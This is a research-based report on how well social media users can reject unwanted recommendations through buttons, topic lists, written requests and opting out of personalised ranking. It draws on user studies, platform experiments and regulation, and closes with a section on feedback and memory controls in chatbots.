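Almost everyone knew the dislike button, which is visible under the video, but few used it against unwanted recommendations, and those who did had a low opinion of it. The two buttons that people used most readily are in a menu. Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough estimate of the share of people with unwanted recommendations who have ever used each button against them: 46% for "Not interested", 35% for dislike and 28% for each of the other two. Even a single press years ago counts as use.

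People may also say they know a button when they don't. To guard against this, Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, asked 75 people which of 35 Facebook settings existed, 24 of them real and 11 made up. About half did no better than chance. Most participants believed that Facebook had no settings for personalising the ads in its feeds, although it did.

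The same researchers then asked 36 other people to find particular settings on Facebook, and every one of them struggled with at least one. When the researchers then showed them the settings, 94% changed something. People are more likely to change a setting when a researcher points it out, so the figure probably overstates how many would change one on their own. But it suggests that many people leave settings alone because they haven't come across them, rather than because they are happy with the defaults.

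People who find and change a setting may not know when it stops applying. Hsu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people had set their Facebook feed to show the newest posts first and didn't realise that Facebook switched it back after a while.

Social media companies also let people choose between seeing all content and reducing the amount of sensitive content they see. In Britain, only 26% of people say they use such controls, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Are content controls the answer to helping people curate their online feeds*, written with the regulator Ofcom. About as many adults, 27%, had recently seen something potentially harmful on social media. According to the article, use is low because people are unaware of the controls, but also because of jargon, complicated layouts and defaults that don't match what people need.

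But awareness alone doesn't lead people to act. When Twitter introduced a ranked timeline in 2016, angry users spread the hashtag #RIPTwitter. Slate's *Twitter’s New Order* reported a year later that fewer than 2% of users had opted out. Twitter had at first changed so little that casual users hardly noticed. Low use can mean that people are content, haven't noticed a change, or see no point in trying. Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don’t understand how the site’s news feed works* reported in 2018 that notable shares of American users felt ordinary people had little control over the feed and had never tried to influence it.

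People also forget to use controls they know about. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, gave 15 people a browser extension for YouTube Shorts in which they could write down what they wanted to see more of or avoid. For ten days, one group got short prompts while scrolling. For example, someone who had watched several gaming clips and then disliked one might get a suggestion to avoid video games. The other group had to open the tool on their own initiative. People who got prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for the others, equivalent to one refinement among seven people. The group without prompts tended to lose track of the tool, even though they had agreed to test it.

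### Telling whether a press worked

Users who press "Not interested" can't easily tell whether it worked, because they don't see what the feed would have shown otherwise. The effect may be delayed, and the feed also changes by chance and in response to what else they view. *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds* (2025) notes that people's sense of agency stays low because they can't tell whether their strategies work.

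Mozilla's experiment on YouTube gives an idea of how hard this is. At the rates it found, "Not interested" would reduce the share of similar videos from 2.3% to about 2.05%, and "Don't recommend channel" would reduce the share from the same channel from 0.4% to 0.1%. Suppose someone presses a button once and then checks the next 100 recommendations. If each recommendation were an independent draw, the chance of seeing nothing unwanted would be

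chance of seeing none = (1 − share of unwanted recommendations)^100

| What the user looks for | If the press does nothing | If the press works as well as in Mozilla's test |
|---|---|---|
| A similar video, after "Not interested" | 10% | 13% |
| A video from the same channel, after "Don't recommend channel" | 67% | 90% |

These figures are only rough, because real recommendations come in clusters and some people see far more of a channel than others. But they show how misleading a single experience can be. Nearly everyone who presses "Not interested" will soon see another similar video, whether or not the button works. Most people who block a channel will see it vanish, but two thirds of them would have seen that even if the button did nothing.

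A user who counted carefully would still need about 52,000 recommendations after a real press and another 52,000 after a fake one to detect an 11% reduction reliably (with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power). Mozilla's volunteers received an average of only about 25,000 each over the whole study.

Pressing a control repeatedly has a much more visible effect. The Michigan scripts nearly cleared a topic from the homepage, which anyone would notice. But a user may have to press many times with no apparent effect before reaching that point. At Mozilla's rates, someone who would tolerate two more similar videos, like the participant in the Pilot study, would give up after roughly 100 recommendations.

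A user who waits to see results can also wrongly conclude that a button worked, because unwanted recommendations became less common over time even in Mozilla's placebo group.

Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants and found that many controlled their recommendations by trial and error, with limited success. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reported that 39.3% had seen no change. Mozilla's summary that people feel the controls don't change their recommendations at all overstates a view held by a minority. That view is also weak evidence that the controls fail, because many people would hold it even if the controls had a small effect.

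### Why users prefer the channel button

People in the Michigan survey rated "Don't recommend channel" well above "Not interested", although the results from the scripts showed the opposite. The gap is too large to dismiss as noise, since each rating had a margin of error of about 0.3.

The users may be right about their own experience. The survey's ranking of the buttons nearly matches the ranking from Mozilla's experiment, which is closer to ordinary use than the scripts are.

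Another possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that users can judge success more easily for a channel than for a topic. A channel has a name, so the user knows what should be missing and can recognise it if it returns. Because topics are loosely defined, someone who rejects a video about a court case and later sees one about an election may count that as a failure, even if YouTube has removed a dozen other videos about court cases. A given channel also rarely reappears even without the button, so users would rate the button well even if it were less effective.

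The two groups of raters also differed. Only about a third of people know about the channel button, and they may be more experienced users who choose the right moment to press it. Surveying people on how often they had pressed each button, and on what, would help separate these explanations.

### Folk theories

Users can't observe how the system works, so they come up with their own explanations, which researchers call folk theories. In *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, Eslami and colleagues (2016) interviewed 40 Facebook users and collected ten such theories. They built a tool that showed each person's feed next to everything their friends had posted, and asked what could explain the difference. Fewer than half the participants had known that an algorithm was choosing posts for them, according to Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious*, which lists the theories.

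The Control Panel Theory is about rejecting posts. One participant had hidden daily horoscopes and thought this might be why they no longer appeared. That may well be the reason, but the horoscopes would also have disappeared if the participant's friends had stopped posting them. The Personal Engagement Theory holds that the more you interact with someone, the more of their posts you see. One person who described it liked posts and then hid them, to show appreciation without getting too much of the same thing.

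In Facebook's records, this user would have looked like one of the "superhiders" whose hides Facebook decided to discount, even though this person did want to see less. People with opposite intentions can leave the same record, and a folk theory may explain why their intentions differ.

Other participants thought that Facebook picked posts at random, or that it was all-seeing and impossible to understand. These beliefs give a user no reason to use the controls. When asked how they would change their feeds, participants used only the two theories about hiding and interacting, and eight of the 40 could think of no way to do it. One woman said, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!" when asked how she would get Facebook to show a story by her cousin.

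People can use a control effectively even when they misunderstand how it works. Quartz describes a 1986 study of home heating by Willett Kempton, in which some people thought of a thermostat as a tap that lets more heat through the further they turn it. Thermostats don't work that way, but in some cases these people used less energy than those who understood the device better. Similarly, a YouTube user who wrongly believed that 40 presses of "Not interested" trigger a ban on the topic would press often enough to get something close to a ban. A user who correctly thinks of one press as weak evidence might not bother.

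### Controls that do nothing

If people can't observe a control's effect, they may judge it by whether they feel in control. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave some people a slider that was supposed to control the popularity of the posts shown in a Twitter feed. The slider worked for some of them and shuffled the posts at random for others. People with a slider were more satisfied than people without one, whether or not it worked. The fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

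When the posts didn't match the setting, people often blamed themselves, whether the slider was real or fake. This matters for oversight because people who think they have misused a control have no reason to report that it is broken. Outside the experiment, people's use of the controls on their own social media made little difference to their satisfaction.

A larger study found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 Americans from a nationally representative panel browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. The researchers randomly gave them a working slider, a fake one, no control, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. Another group got a shuffled feed without any control, to test whether people just enjoyed the variety. The researchers estimated that a slider raised satisfaction by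 about 0.13 points on the seven-point scale.

One reason is that most people ignored the slider. Only 32% of those with the working slider and 28% of those with the fake one used it. Among people who used the fake slider, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. The working slider gave people no clearer sense of control than the fake one. The swap button and the shuffled feed made little difference to satisfaction, so the researchers concluded that the small effect came from people expecting the slider to help, not from clicking or variety.

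The researchers then repeated the test with 123 Twitter users on their own feeds. More than 60% now used the slider, but average satisfaction again hardly changed. Feelings of control rose by similar amounts with the real slider and the fake one, though the estimates are imprecise because the sample was so small.

Hsu and colleagues suggest that the original effect was so much larger because people in the 2018 experiment saw only ten posts at a time. Moving even the fake slider showed them new posts, which would have been a real benefit rather than a placebo effect. In the later experiment, people could see more posts by scrolling. The smaller estimate also fits with *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, which found across 17 experiments with 10,825 participants that having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances.

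Neither slider experiment tested rejection buttons. A slider rearranges the posts at once, whereas a button like "See less like this" gives no immediate feedback, and its effect lasts for an unknown period. The button's placebo effect could be weaker because nothing visibly happens, or stronger because users see no evidence that it failed. But if people can barely tell a real slider from a fake one when the posts change in front of them, they are unlikely to do better when the effect is delayed. If TikTok's reset was a placebo, as alleged, its users would have had little chance of noticing.

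### Liking a song to hear a different one

The woman who wanted to see her cousin's story said she would act if Facebook told her how. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) told people what an algorithm paid attention to and watched what they did, in a music experiment described in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657 of them. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them.

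Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. They told a third group nothing new. During the sessions, the player actually picked songs at random from the same pool for everyone, so differences between the groups could come only from the instructions.

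People who thought that likes and dislikes counted used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought that listening time counted. People who had been told nothing new fell in between. The "listening time" group gave about three fewer likes and dislikes than this middle group, although its instructions hadn't mentioned the buttons. Apparently people already assumed that likes mattered and used the buttons less once they heard that listening time mattered more.

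The researchers also led half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end and the other half to believe the study was about the general public's taste. Those expecting recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They also listened to each song for less time, as if they were training the system instead of enjoying the music.

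People told about likes might have given more of them to please the researchers. That motive is a poor explanation for the effect of expecting recommendations, because each person saw only one version of the study's purpose, and neither version specified which behaviour counted.

Cen and colleagues describe the difference between two kinds of user with a simple model. U(z, b) is what a user gets out of responding to item z with behaviour b, such as watching to the end. A naive user picks the response that is best right now:

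choose b to maximise U(z, b)

A strategic user also considers how today's response will affect the next recommendations, and picks a way of responding that is best over all T of them:

maximise the expected value of U(z₁, b₁) + U(z₂, b₂) + … + U(z_T, b_T)

Suppose a woman would get 3 units of enjoyment from a cat video. She believes that if she watches it, her next ten recommendations will all be cat videos, which would bore her and give her only 1 unit each. If she skips it, she believes her next ten will stay varied and give her 2 units each. She expects 3 + 10 = 13 units from watching and 20 from skipping, so she skips a video she would have enjoyed. Her choice depends on what she believes about the algorithm, even if that belief is wrong.

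The platform records only the skip, so a model that treats skips as dislikes learns that she doesn't like cats. Likes can mislead too. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk, explaining, "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm." Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed so that similar ones wouldn't dominate their recommendations.

Such a like means "show me more of this kind" rather than "I enjoyed this". That may be exactly the information needed to choose the next songs, but it is misleading when the system uses it to replay the same Blink-182 song or to recommend that song to other punk fans with similar taste. A dislike can likewise mean "that's enough for now", and a model that treats it as distaste may remove too much.

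Steering also makes it harder for a company to compare two versions of its system. In the experiment, one group gave 80% more likes and dislikes than another to songs from the same pool. A company that saw such a difference in likes after changing its algorithm might conclude that people preferred the new recommendations, when they were pressing more because they disliked the new feed and were trying to change it.

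What a company says about its controls can therefore affect how much people use them. TikTok's advice to "simply use and enjoy the app" might discourage people from pressing "Not interested", just as hearing about listening time discouraged likes and dislikes. Telling people that rejections count might encourage them to press it. Nobody has tested either message on TikTok, but a company could do so cheaply.

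Some people hide their behaviour from the system instead of using it to signal what they want. Participants told Cen and colleagues that they opened links in private browsing mode to avoid spoiling their recommendations, or kept several YouTube accounts. According to Engadget, some of Mozilla's volunteers watched YouTube while logged out or through a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from. Viewing that the system doesn't link to a user's profile can't skew their recommendations, but it can't improve them either.

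About 47% of the music participants described steering algorithms in their everyday lives. This figure is uncertain because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The experiment is better evidence that steering is common, and not only among young people. People over 35 who expected recommendations also gave more likes and dislikes, while those under 35 relied more on quick skips.

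The experiment can't show whether steering works, because participants got random songs whatever they did. Participants were also told explicitly what the algorithm tracked, which platforms seldom disclose. A user who misunderstands the algorithm could try just as hard to steer it and get worse recommendations, for instance by watching an annoying video to the end so they can leave an angry comment.

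### The work of rejecting

Having to see an unwanted video before rejecting it is a greater burden than pressing the button, which takes seconds. Liu and colleagues point out that these controls only respond to a bad recommendation, so the harm may already be done, and that they can't replace moderation by the platform. Clearing a topic can take up to 40 presses, which means up to 40 more encounters with it. That is tedious for someone bored with football, but Kailey Stephen-Lane was trying to avoid videos that worsened her obsessive compulsive disorder. People with the strongest reasons to reject a topic may find it most painful to do so, and they are probably shown the most of it.

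Users can instead set limits in advance. Jhaver and colleagues (2023), in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, interviewed 24 social media users about mock-ups of word filters, sliders for how toxic a post may be, and simple on-off switches. They asked about the work of choosing such settings and about who should be responsible for moderation. A word filter can save people from hiding similar posts one by one, but they have to keep its list of words up to date. A platform that lets people filter abuse for themselves may also treat whatever abuse gets through as their oversight, though they never chose to receive it.

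Many people still seem willing to use controls rather than leave everything to the platform. Among those who knew about "Not interested" or the channel button and had a reason to use it, over 80% had done so. People in the music experiment put in extra effort when they expected better recommendations in return, and frequent users of music services put in the most. In the Twitter experiments, slider use roughly doubled when people browsed their own feeds instead of a feed built around general topics, though the researchers had also recruited the two groups differently.

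People may find controls more worth the effort when they can see the results. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that people could recognise which version of their own feed reflected the values they had chosen, though less easily when they combined several values.

People seem to resist having to take the initiative repeatedly. In the Compass study, people who got prompts refined their feeds far more than those who didn't, yet they rated the extension about as easy to use (84.1 out of 100, against 83.2). By the researchers' measure, 49% of the videos in their feeds were ones they wanted to see, compared with 20% for the other group. The prompts don't explain all of that difference, because the extension also imitated viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's recommendations, and inserted and removed videos itself. People without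 prompts had to start the imitation by hand, and did so fewer than twice each on average.

Barua and colleagues moved most of the repetitive work from the user to the software, and left the user to decide what the software should aim for. A platform could do something similar without imitating anyone. After a user rejects a second item on the same subject, for example, it could ask whether they want less of the subject, less of that channel only, or neither. The user would have one more question to answer but might avoid dozens of presses, and the platform would no longer have to guess what the rejections meant.

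## Topic lists, written requests and switching personalisation off

Someone who presses "Not interested" on a phone maker's launch video may be tired of phones, of advertising or of that company, and the system has to infer which. Newer controls let people be more specific by editing a list of the topics the platform has inferred, or by typing a request that a language model turns into changes to the feed. People can also turn off personalised ranking altogether. EU law requires the largest platforms to provide that option, and Meta has begun offering it to American teenagers under a legal settlement.

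### What Meta's controls cover

Instagram first tested Your Algorithm on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025. It added the feature to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. Users who find an unwelcome subject in the feature's list of inferred topics can ask to see less of it right away, whereas to use a button on a post they must wait for another video about it.

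So far the list contains only topics. Gujarat Samachar's *Instagram is set to launch ‘your algorithm’ feature* (2026) reported that Instagram plans to later let people prioritise particular people, moods and "vibes".

The list may not affect the whole feed either. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* explains how Instagram ranks posts from accounts the user follows. Meta lists muting, hiding and choosing favourites as ways to customise the result, but not Your Algorithm, even though it updated the page at the end of June. Suggested posts come from a separate system, so perhaps the topic list affects only those. In that case, someone who asked for less football would still see a friend's football posts. The ranking also uses predictions unrelated to topics, such as how likely the first post is to keep the user in the feed for the rest of the session.

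Threads, Meta's text-based network, lets users ask for changes to their feed in writing. When Dear Algo launched in February 2026, users wrote a public post beginning with "Dear Algo" and asking for more or less of something, and Threads adjusted their feed for three days. That suits a passing interest, such as a football tournament, but someone trying to avoid gambling videos would have to repeat the request publicly about twice a week.

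Meta's March 2026 list of its controls, *User Control*, covers both features in one line about entering topics to see more or less of. Meta does not specify there how strongly a request affects the ranking, how long an edit on Instagram lasts, or whether later viewing can override it. Some older controls are more definite, such as the option to "snooze" suggested posts for 30 days.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has presented Your Algorithm as a response to people's loss of control. As software gets better at predicting what people want, "our sense of agency gets smaller", he wrote in a post quoted in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*. He has also shown prototypes that open the list with a gesture or from a button on each Reel, which could help, since people tend to forget controls they have to look for. But many users were still asking for a chronological feed of the people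 they follow, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026).

### One request, three controls

Suppose a user wants fewer promotional videos and more phone reviews.

Users can press a "Not interested" button on a phone maker's launch video and an "Interested" button on a good review. After the first press, the system may show less about phones in general, including reviews. After the second, it may show more about phones, more from that reviewer or more long videos.

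A user who asks for more about smartphones in a topic list gets reviews, but also advertising for phones. The list is unlikely to include "promotional", because the word describes a video's purpose rather than its subject. Turning down "shopping" might remove some promotions, along with reviews that help people decide what to buy. Many people judge posts for reasons that don't fit a topic. In Goyal and colleagues' Pilot study, eight of the ten participants reacted to at least one post for a reason other than its subject. One marked a post down because they didn't consider the source credible.

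A word filter comes closer. Meta's example is a vegetarian who hides suggested posts with "steak" in the caption or hashtags. Our user could hide "sponsored", but that would also remove a review captioned "not sponsored" and would miss unlabelled promotions.

A written instruction can express both wishes at once, but the software still has to decide what they mean. Suppose a language model rates each video from 0 to 6 on how promotional it is, and again on how much it is a phone review. The system could then combine the ratings using weights between −1 and 1:

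score = (weight for promotion × promotion rating) + (weight for reviews × review rating)

The table compares the controls using invented ratings, given in brackets with promotion first. The last two columns show the score under two possible readings of the request.

| Video | "Not interested" on the launch video | More "smartphones" in the topic list | Written request, weights −1 and 1 | Written request, weights −1 and 0.5 |
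|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent phone review (0, 6) | May fall | Rises | 6 | 3 |
| Phone review paid for by the maker (4, 5) | May fall | Rises | 1 | −1.5 |
| Recipe (0, 0) | No change | No change | 0 | 0 |
| Phone maker's launch video (6, 1) | Falls | Rises | −5 | −5.5 |
| Promotional video for trainers (6, 0) | May not change | No change | −6 | −6 |

Only the written request both separates the independent review from the launch video and moves the trainers down. But the paid review is both a promotion and a phone review. With equal weights it ranks above the recipe, and with a lower weight for reviews it ranks below the recipe. If the model takes "fewer" to mean "none" and creates a filter, the paid review disappears. All three are reasonable readings of the request, and the user can't tell which one the system has chosen unless the system shows it.

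The request could also fail to cover what the user had in mind. On Instagram, the system that supplies paid adverts is separate from the one that ranks posts from followed accounts. Someone who meant adverts when they wrote "promotional videos" might see as many adverts as before and conclude that the request had no effect.

### From a request to rules

Goyal and colleagues dealt with this ambiguity by letting people check how the system interprets their request. In Pilot, a language model turns a request into proposed rules, such as a filter or a weight for a topic, and each takes effect only if the user accepts it. A fixed formula then ranks the posts, so the language model never scores them. Our user could reject a rule that hid paid reviews, but only if they noticed that it would hide them.

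The proposed rules could be too literal. One participant asked for academic papers and got the keyword "academic", which few paper announcements contain. The participant complained that the system "just rephrased what I wrote". The most elaborate version of Pilot could also match posts by meaning. It required a closer match to exclude a post than to include one, because people can see when an unwanted post gets through but can't see what has been removed.

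The simplest of Pilot's three versions had only preference buttons on posts, a choice of sources and a label for text that looked machine-written. The middle version added written requests, word and author filters, and a visible list of the user's preferences. The fullest version also offered topic matching, adjustable weights, explanations and a history of changes.

In the fullest version, nine of the ten still used the buttons. Only four typed a request, because the others had already got what they wanted in other ways. Most set the general direction with the broader controls and then corrected individual posts as they read. Written requests therefore seem more likely to supplement rejection buttons than replace them.

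Nine of the ten participants agreed that they trusted the fullest version's interpretation of their preferences, compared with eight for the simplest version and six for the middle one. With so few people, these differences could be due to chance, but the interviews suggest that the middle version scored lowest because it showed people their rules without showing how those rules had affected the feed. One participant, who discovered a filter that matched nothing, said that without such information "you just start piling on filters".

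Six participants wanted more variety or balance, but none of the versions let them ask for it directly. One wanted about 10% of the feed to ignore their preferences. Topic lists also give users no direct way to ask for variety or balance, because they adjust subjects one at a time and not the overall mix.

### Better feeds and stronger feelings of control

The experiments with fake sliders showed that a control can make people feel more in charge without improving what they see. Of four recent experiments with newer kinds of control, only the test of Compass, the browser extension for YouTube Shorts, measured both how in charge people felt and whether what they saw improved.

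| System | Participants | Was the feed better? | Did people feel more in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 7, then 10 | Not measured | Yes, according to all 7 in the first study |
| Compass | 15, over ten days | Yes for wanted topics, no clear difference for unwanted ones | Yes |
| Feed elicitation interviews | 400 | Yes, on average | Not measured |
| Ranking by values | 141, then 250 | Not measured | Not measured |

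The largest of these experiments provides the best evidence that written requests improve a feed. Popowski and colleagues asked 400 Americans to describe a feed they would like on Bluesky. Half then answered questions from a language model about the feed's purpose and topics, and the tone and quality of its posts. The other half got brief written advice on the same points and wrote a second description themselves. To build a feed from each description, a language model removed irrelevant posts from a stock of 20,000 and then scored the rest.

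Each person compared their two feeds without being told which was which. In the interview group, 48% preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred the one from their first description and 23% had no preference. The advice group split almost evenly. Both groups had a second chance to think about what they wanted, so this suggests the improvement came from the questions.

People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50% in the feeds based on their first descriptions, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more liked post and one fewer disliked. People often forgot to mention things they didn't want until the interviewer asked. Some were glad to be rid of self-promotion or posts that were just advertising links, like the promotional videos in our example.

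The gain is modest, and for almost three in ten people the interview made the feed worse. Many of them found the new feed repetitive or too narrow. One person had asked for *Star Wars* in both descriptions but got less of it after the interview, perhaps because the extra preferences diluted the main one. The interviewer also had no information about which posts were available, so it could encourage someone to ask for very specific posts that didn't exist. A real platform has far more posts, which might reduce this problem.

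Compass tested written preferences over a longer period and on a real platform, YouTube. Eight people used the full version, which included prompts and continuous steering of recommendations, and seven used the manual version. The steering started whenever fewer than 6% of recent videos matched a topic the user wanted.

Barua and colleagues report that people with the full version spent 59% of their viewing time on topics they had asked for, compared with 21% in the other group. Those people also rated their control over the feed higher, averaging 5.28 against 4.19. But the gap in wanted videos was there from the start and narrowed over the sessions, so ten days may be too short to show how large the lasting benefit is.

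The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they saw of the topics they wanted to avoid. Both versions automatically hid videos that matched an "Avoid" request, so there was little reason for the groups to differ, and the result doesn't show that written rejections failed. To test the rejections, the researchers would have needed a group whose "Avoid" requests did nothing, as with Mozilla's placebo button.

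Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let people rank their feeds by values such as caring, tradition or achievement. A language model rated posts from each person's "For You" feed on X for 19 values, and the system combined those ratings with the weights the person gave each value, using the same kind of sum as in the phone example. People could reject a value by giving it a negative weight. Someone tired of boasting could lower the weight on "achievement" without naming a topic or an account.

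The researchers tested whether people could tell the feed ranked by their values from X's own ranking when they saw the two side by side. Guessing would be right half the time. In the first experiment, which used one value at a time, 141 people were right in 76% of trials. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one weight were right 73% of the time, and those who changed several, 62%.

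The experiments show that this kind of control can have a visible effect, but they tested whether people could recognise a feed, not which feed they preferred. People who had changed several weights were wrong more than a third of the time even with both feeds in front of them, and a user of Your Algorithm has no second feed to compare.

### Keeping track of old instructions

Preferences also go out of date. The user who wanted phone reviews will probably stop wanting them after buying a phone, but a system that has stored the request may keep showing them.

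Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, propose keeping users' written instructions in a log that users can edit. Each instruction would have "up" and "down" controls, for when the system has done too little or too much. Our user could delete "more phone reviews" after buying the phone and keep "fewer promotional videos". If too many promotions still got through, they could press "up" instead of rewording the instruction.

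The proposal would help with what Goyal and colleagues call preference debt, the work that builds up when stored preferences no longer match what someone wants. One Pilot participant expected to mess up their feed with quick reactions and to tidy their preferences every couple of days. The "up" and "down" controls may also be easier to use than numbers. Another participant set a weight without reading the number, then complained about having to choose one.

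A log of the user's instructions may not show how they work together. If "more phone reviews" and "fewer promotional videos" both apply to a paid review, the user needs to know which instruction took priority. Pilot's participants could see all their preferences in one place, but one participant still found it hard to predict how a new preference would interact with the rest.

The ranking must also follow the log. A platform could display a list of instructions while the model relied mostly on viewing time. Goyal and colleagues suggest testing whether changing a visible preference reliably changes later rankings. For example, researchers could give copied accounts the same viewing history, delete an instruction from half of them and compare the feeds. Nobody has tested the log that Cheng and colleagues propose, and they acknowledge that building a ranking system that reliably follows written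 instructions could be difficult.

### The right to refuse personalised ranking

All these controls leave the platform to predict what the user wants. The EU's Digital Services Act also gives people a way to refuse the predictions. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria their recommender systems use and any options for changing them. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time from the part of the interface where the ranking appears. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests or behaviour.

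A platform could comply with Article 38 without offering a chronological feed, for example by showing everyone in a country the same popular videos. The article also doesn't make the unprofiled option the default or specify how long a user's choice must last. In France, Instagram users who choose that option have to do so again each time they open the app, according to *Meta propose un fil sans recommandations aux ados américains* (Loupia, 2026). In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve the choice for Dutch users, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Meta said it would appeal.

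In the United States, the option to switch personalisation off comes from a lawsuit. In August 2026, Meta settled with a coalition of state attorneys general who had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, which Meta denied. The settlement includes a "non-personalized feed" for young users and gives an independent auditor "expansive access to information and resources", according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The auditor will monitor compliance for ten years, The Korea Times' *What could change for US teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026) reported.

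Instagram introduced the new option in early December, as the first part of the settlement to take effect, according to Hutchinson's *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (2026). Teenagers aged 13 to 17 in most states can set their main feed, Reels feed or both to show only posts from accounts they follow, newest first. They can switch back to the personalised feed at any time, unless a parent who supervises the account has made the Following feed the default. They then need the parent's approval, according to Infobae's *Instagram dejará que los adolescentes desactiven el algoritmo* (2026). Loupia reports that only a parent can set this default.

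The settlement also regulates how Meta presents the choice. Meta must offer the feed to each new teen account within ten days of detecting it and repeat the offer every 90 days, unless the teenager turns the reminders off. It can't preselect an answer. These terms should reach teenagers who would never have found the option themselves. Adults get no such offer, although Engadget's *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* points out that many have long asked for a Following feed as their default.

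In a Following feed, unfollowing is a strong control again, because the unfollowed account's posts can't come back as recommendations. But the feed doesn't help our user much, because it leaves out phone reviews from accounts they don't follow and includes every promotional video from accounts they do.

### What changes when people leave ranked feeds

Meta had long resisted making the Following feed a default. According to Engadget, Mosseri said in 2024 that Instagram had tested this several times. He said some people were happy with the feed and others forgot they were in it, but on average they used Instagram steadily less and became less satisfied with it. Their friends also started using it less, so people received fewer likes, comments and messages.

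Mosseri gave no figures, and Meta makes money when people use Instagram more. He also seems to be describing people whom Instagram had moved to the Following feed, some of whom didn't remember being in it. People who choose that feed themselves may be happier there. And if people became less satisfied partly because their friends went quiet, the drop in satisfaction might be smaller when only a few people switch.

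During the 2020 US election, outside researchers worked with Meta to give randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed for three months (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). The volunteers spent much less time on the platforms, which supports that part of Mosseri's account. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil language on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not change measurably.

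So people who leave a ranked feed may swap some unwanted posts for others, because the ranking promoted some material they might have disliked but also limited posts from unreliable sources.

An experiment on X suggests that some effects of ranking remain after people switch it off. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on some political questions, but those who moved the other way showed no comparable change.

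The researchers found a likely reason. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after leaving it. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, and earlier recommendations helped to create that list. A teenager who turns off Instagram's recommendations will still see accounts they followed because of those recommendations, and will have to unfollow the unwanted ones individually.

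## Thumbs-down and other rejections in chatbots

A chatbot writes each answer on request, so its users have no accounts to unfollow as they would in a feed. Hiding a bad answer wouldn't help much either, because the chatbot could make the same mistake again in different words. A rejection is only useful if it changes what the chatbot writes.

A user's rejection of an answer can correct a chatbot in three ways. Suppose a vegan asks for a pasta recipe and gets one with bacon. A complaint can change the next answer in the same conversation. The chatbot can also store the fact that this user is vegan and use it in later conversations. Or the company can use the rejection to train its next model, which will answer everyone. Training would be the wrong response here, because most people who ask for pasta don't want a vegan recipe. But if a user rejects a recipe because it leaves chicken half raw,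 everyone should get the correction.

### Changing the next answer

Gemini users can press a button to regenerate the latest answer and then switch between the versions, according to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*. Pressing the button doesn't indicate what was wrong with the answer, so a user who rejects a recipe because it contains bacon may get another recipe with bacon. A written complaint is more useful because the model produces each answer from the conversation so far, including the complaint.

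Complaining doesn't always improve the next answer, though. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied chats from LMSYS, a collection in which people were mostly trying out and comparing chatbots. They used a scoring model to compare each answer that drew a complaint with the answer that followed. The scoring model rated the later answer higher 58% of the time when it was given the complaint, but only 25% of the time when it wasn't. The chatbots were weaker than the best models of 2025, so the figures are little evidence of how today's chatbots respond to complaints.

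### Correcting what the chatbot remembers

A complaint in one conversation has no effect on the next unless the chatbot stores it. ChatGPT and Claude both keep a memory of the user, and users can read at least part of it. Most feeds don't let users see what they have stored about them.

Suppose the user later stops being vegan. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, they can type a correction into a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, or select "Don't mention this again". The second option makes ChatGPT refer to the diet less often but doesn't delete the source. To remove the diet completely, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first mentioned it, and anything else that contains it. ChatGPT can also list the memories and past chats that contributed to an answer, and the user can mark one as not relevant. Neither the summary nor the list is complete, so a detail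 the user has forgotten could keep affecting answers without appearing in either.

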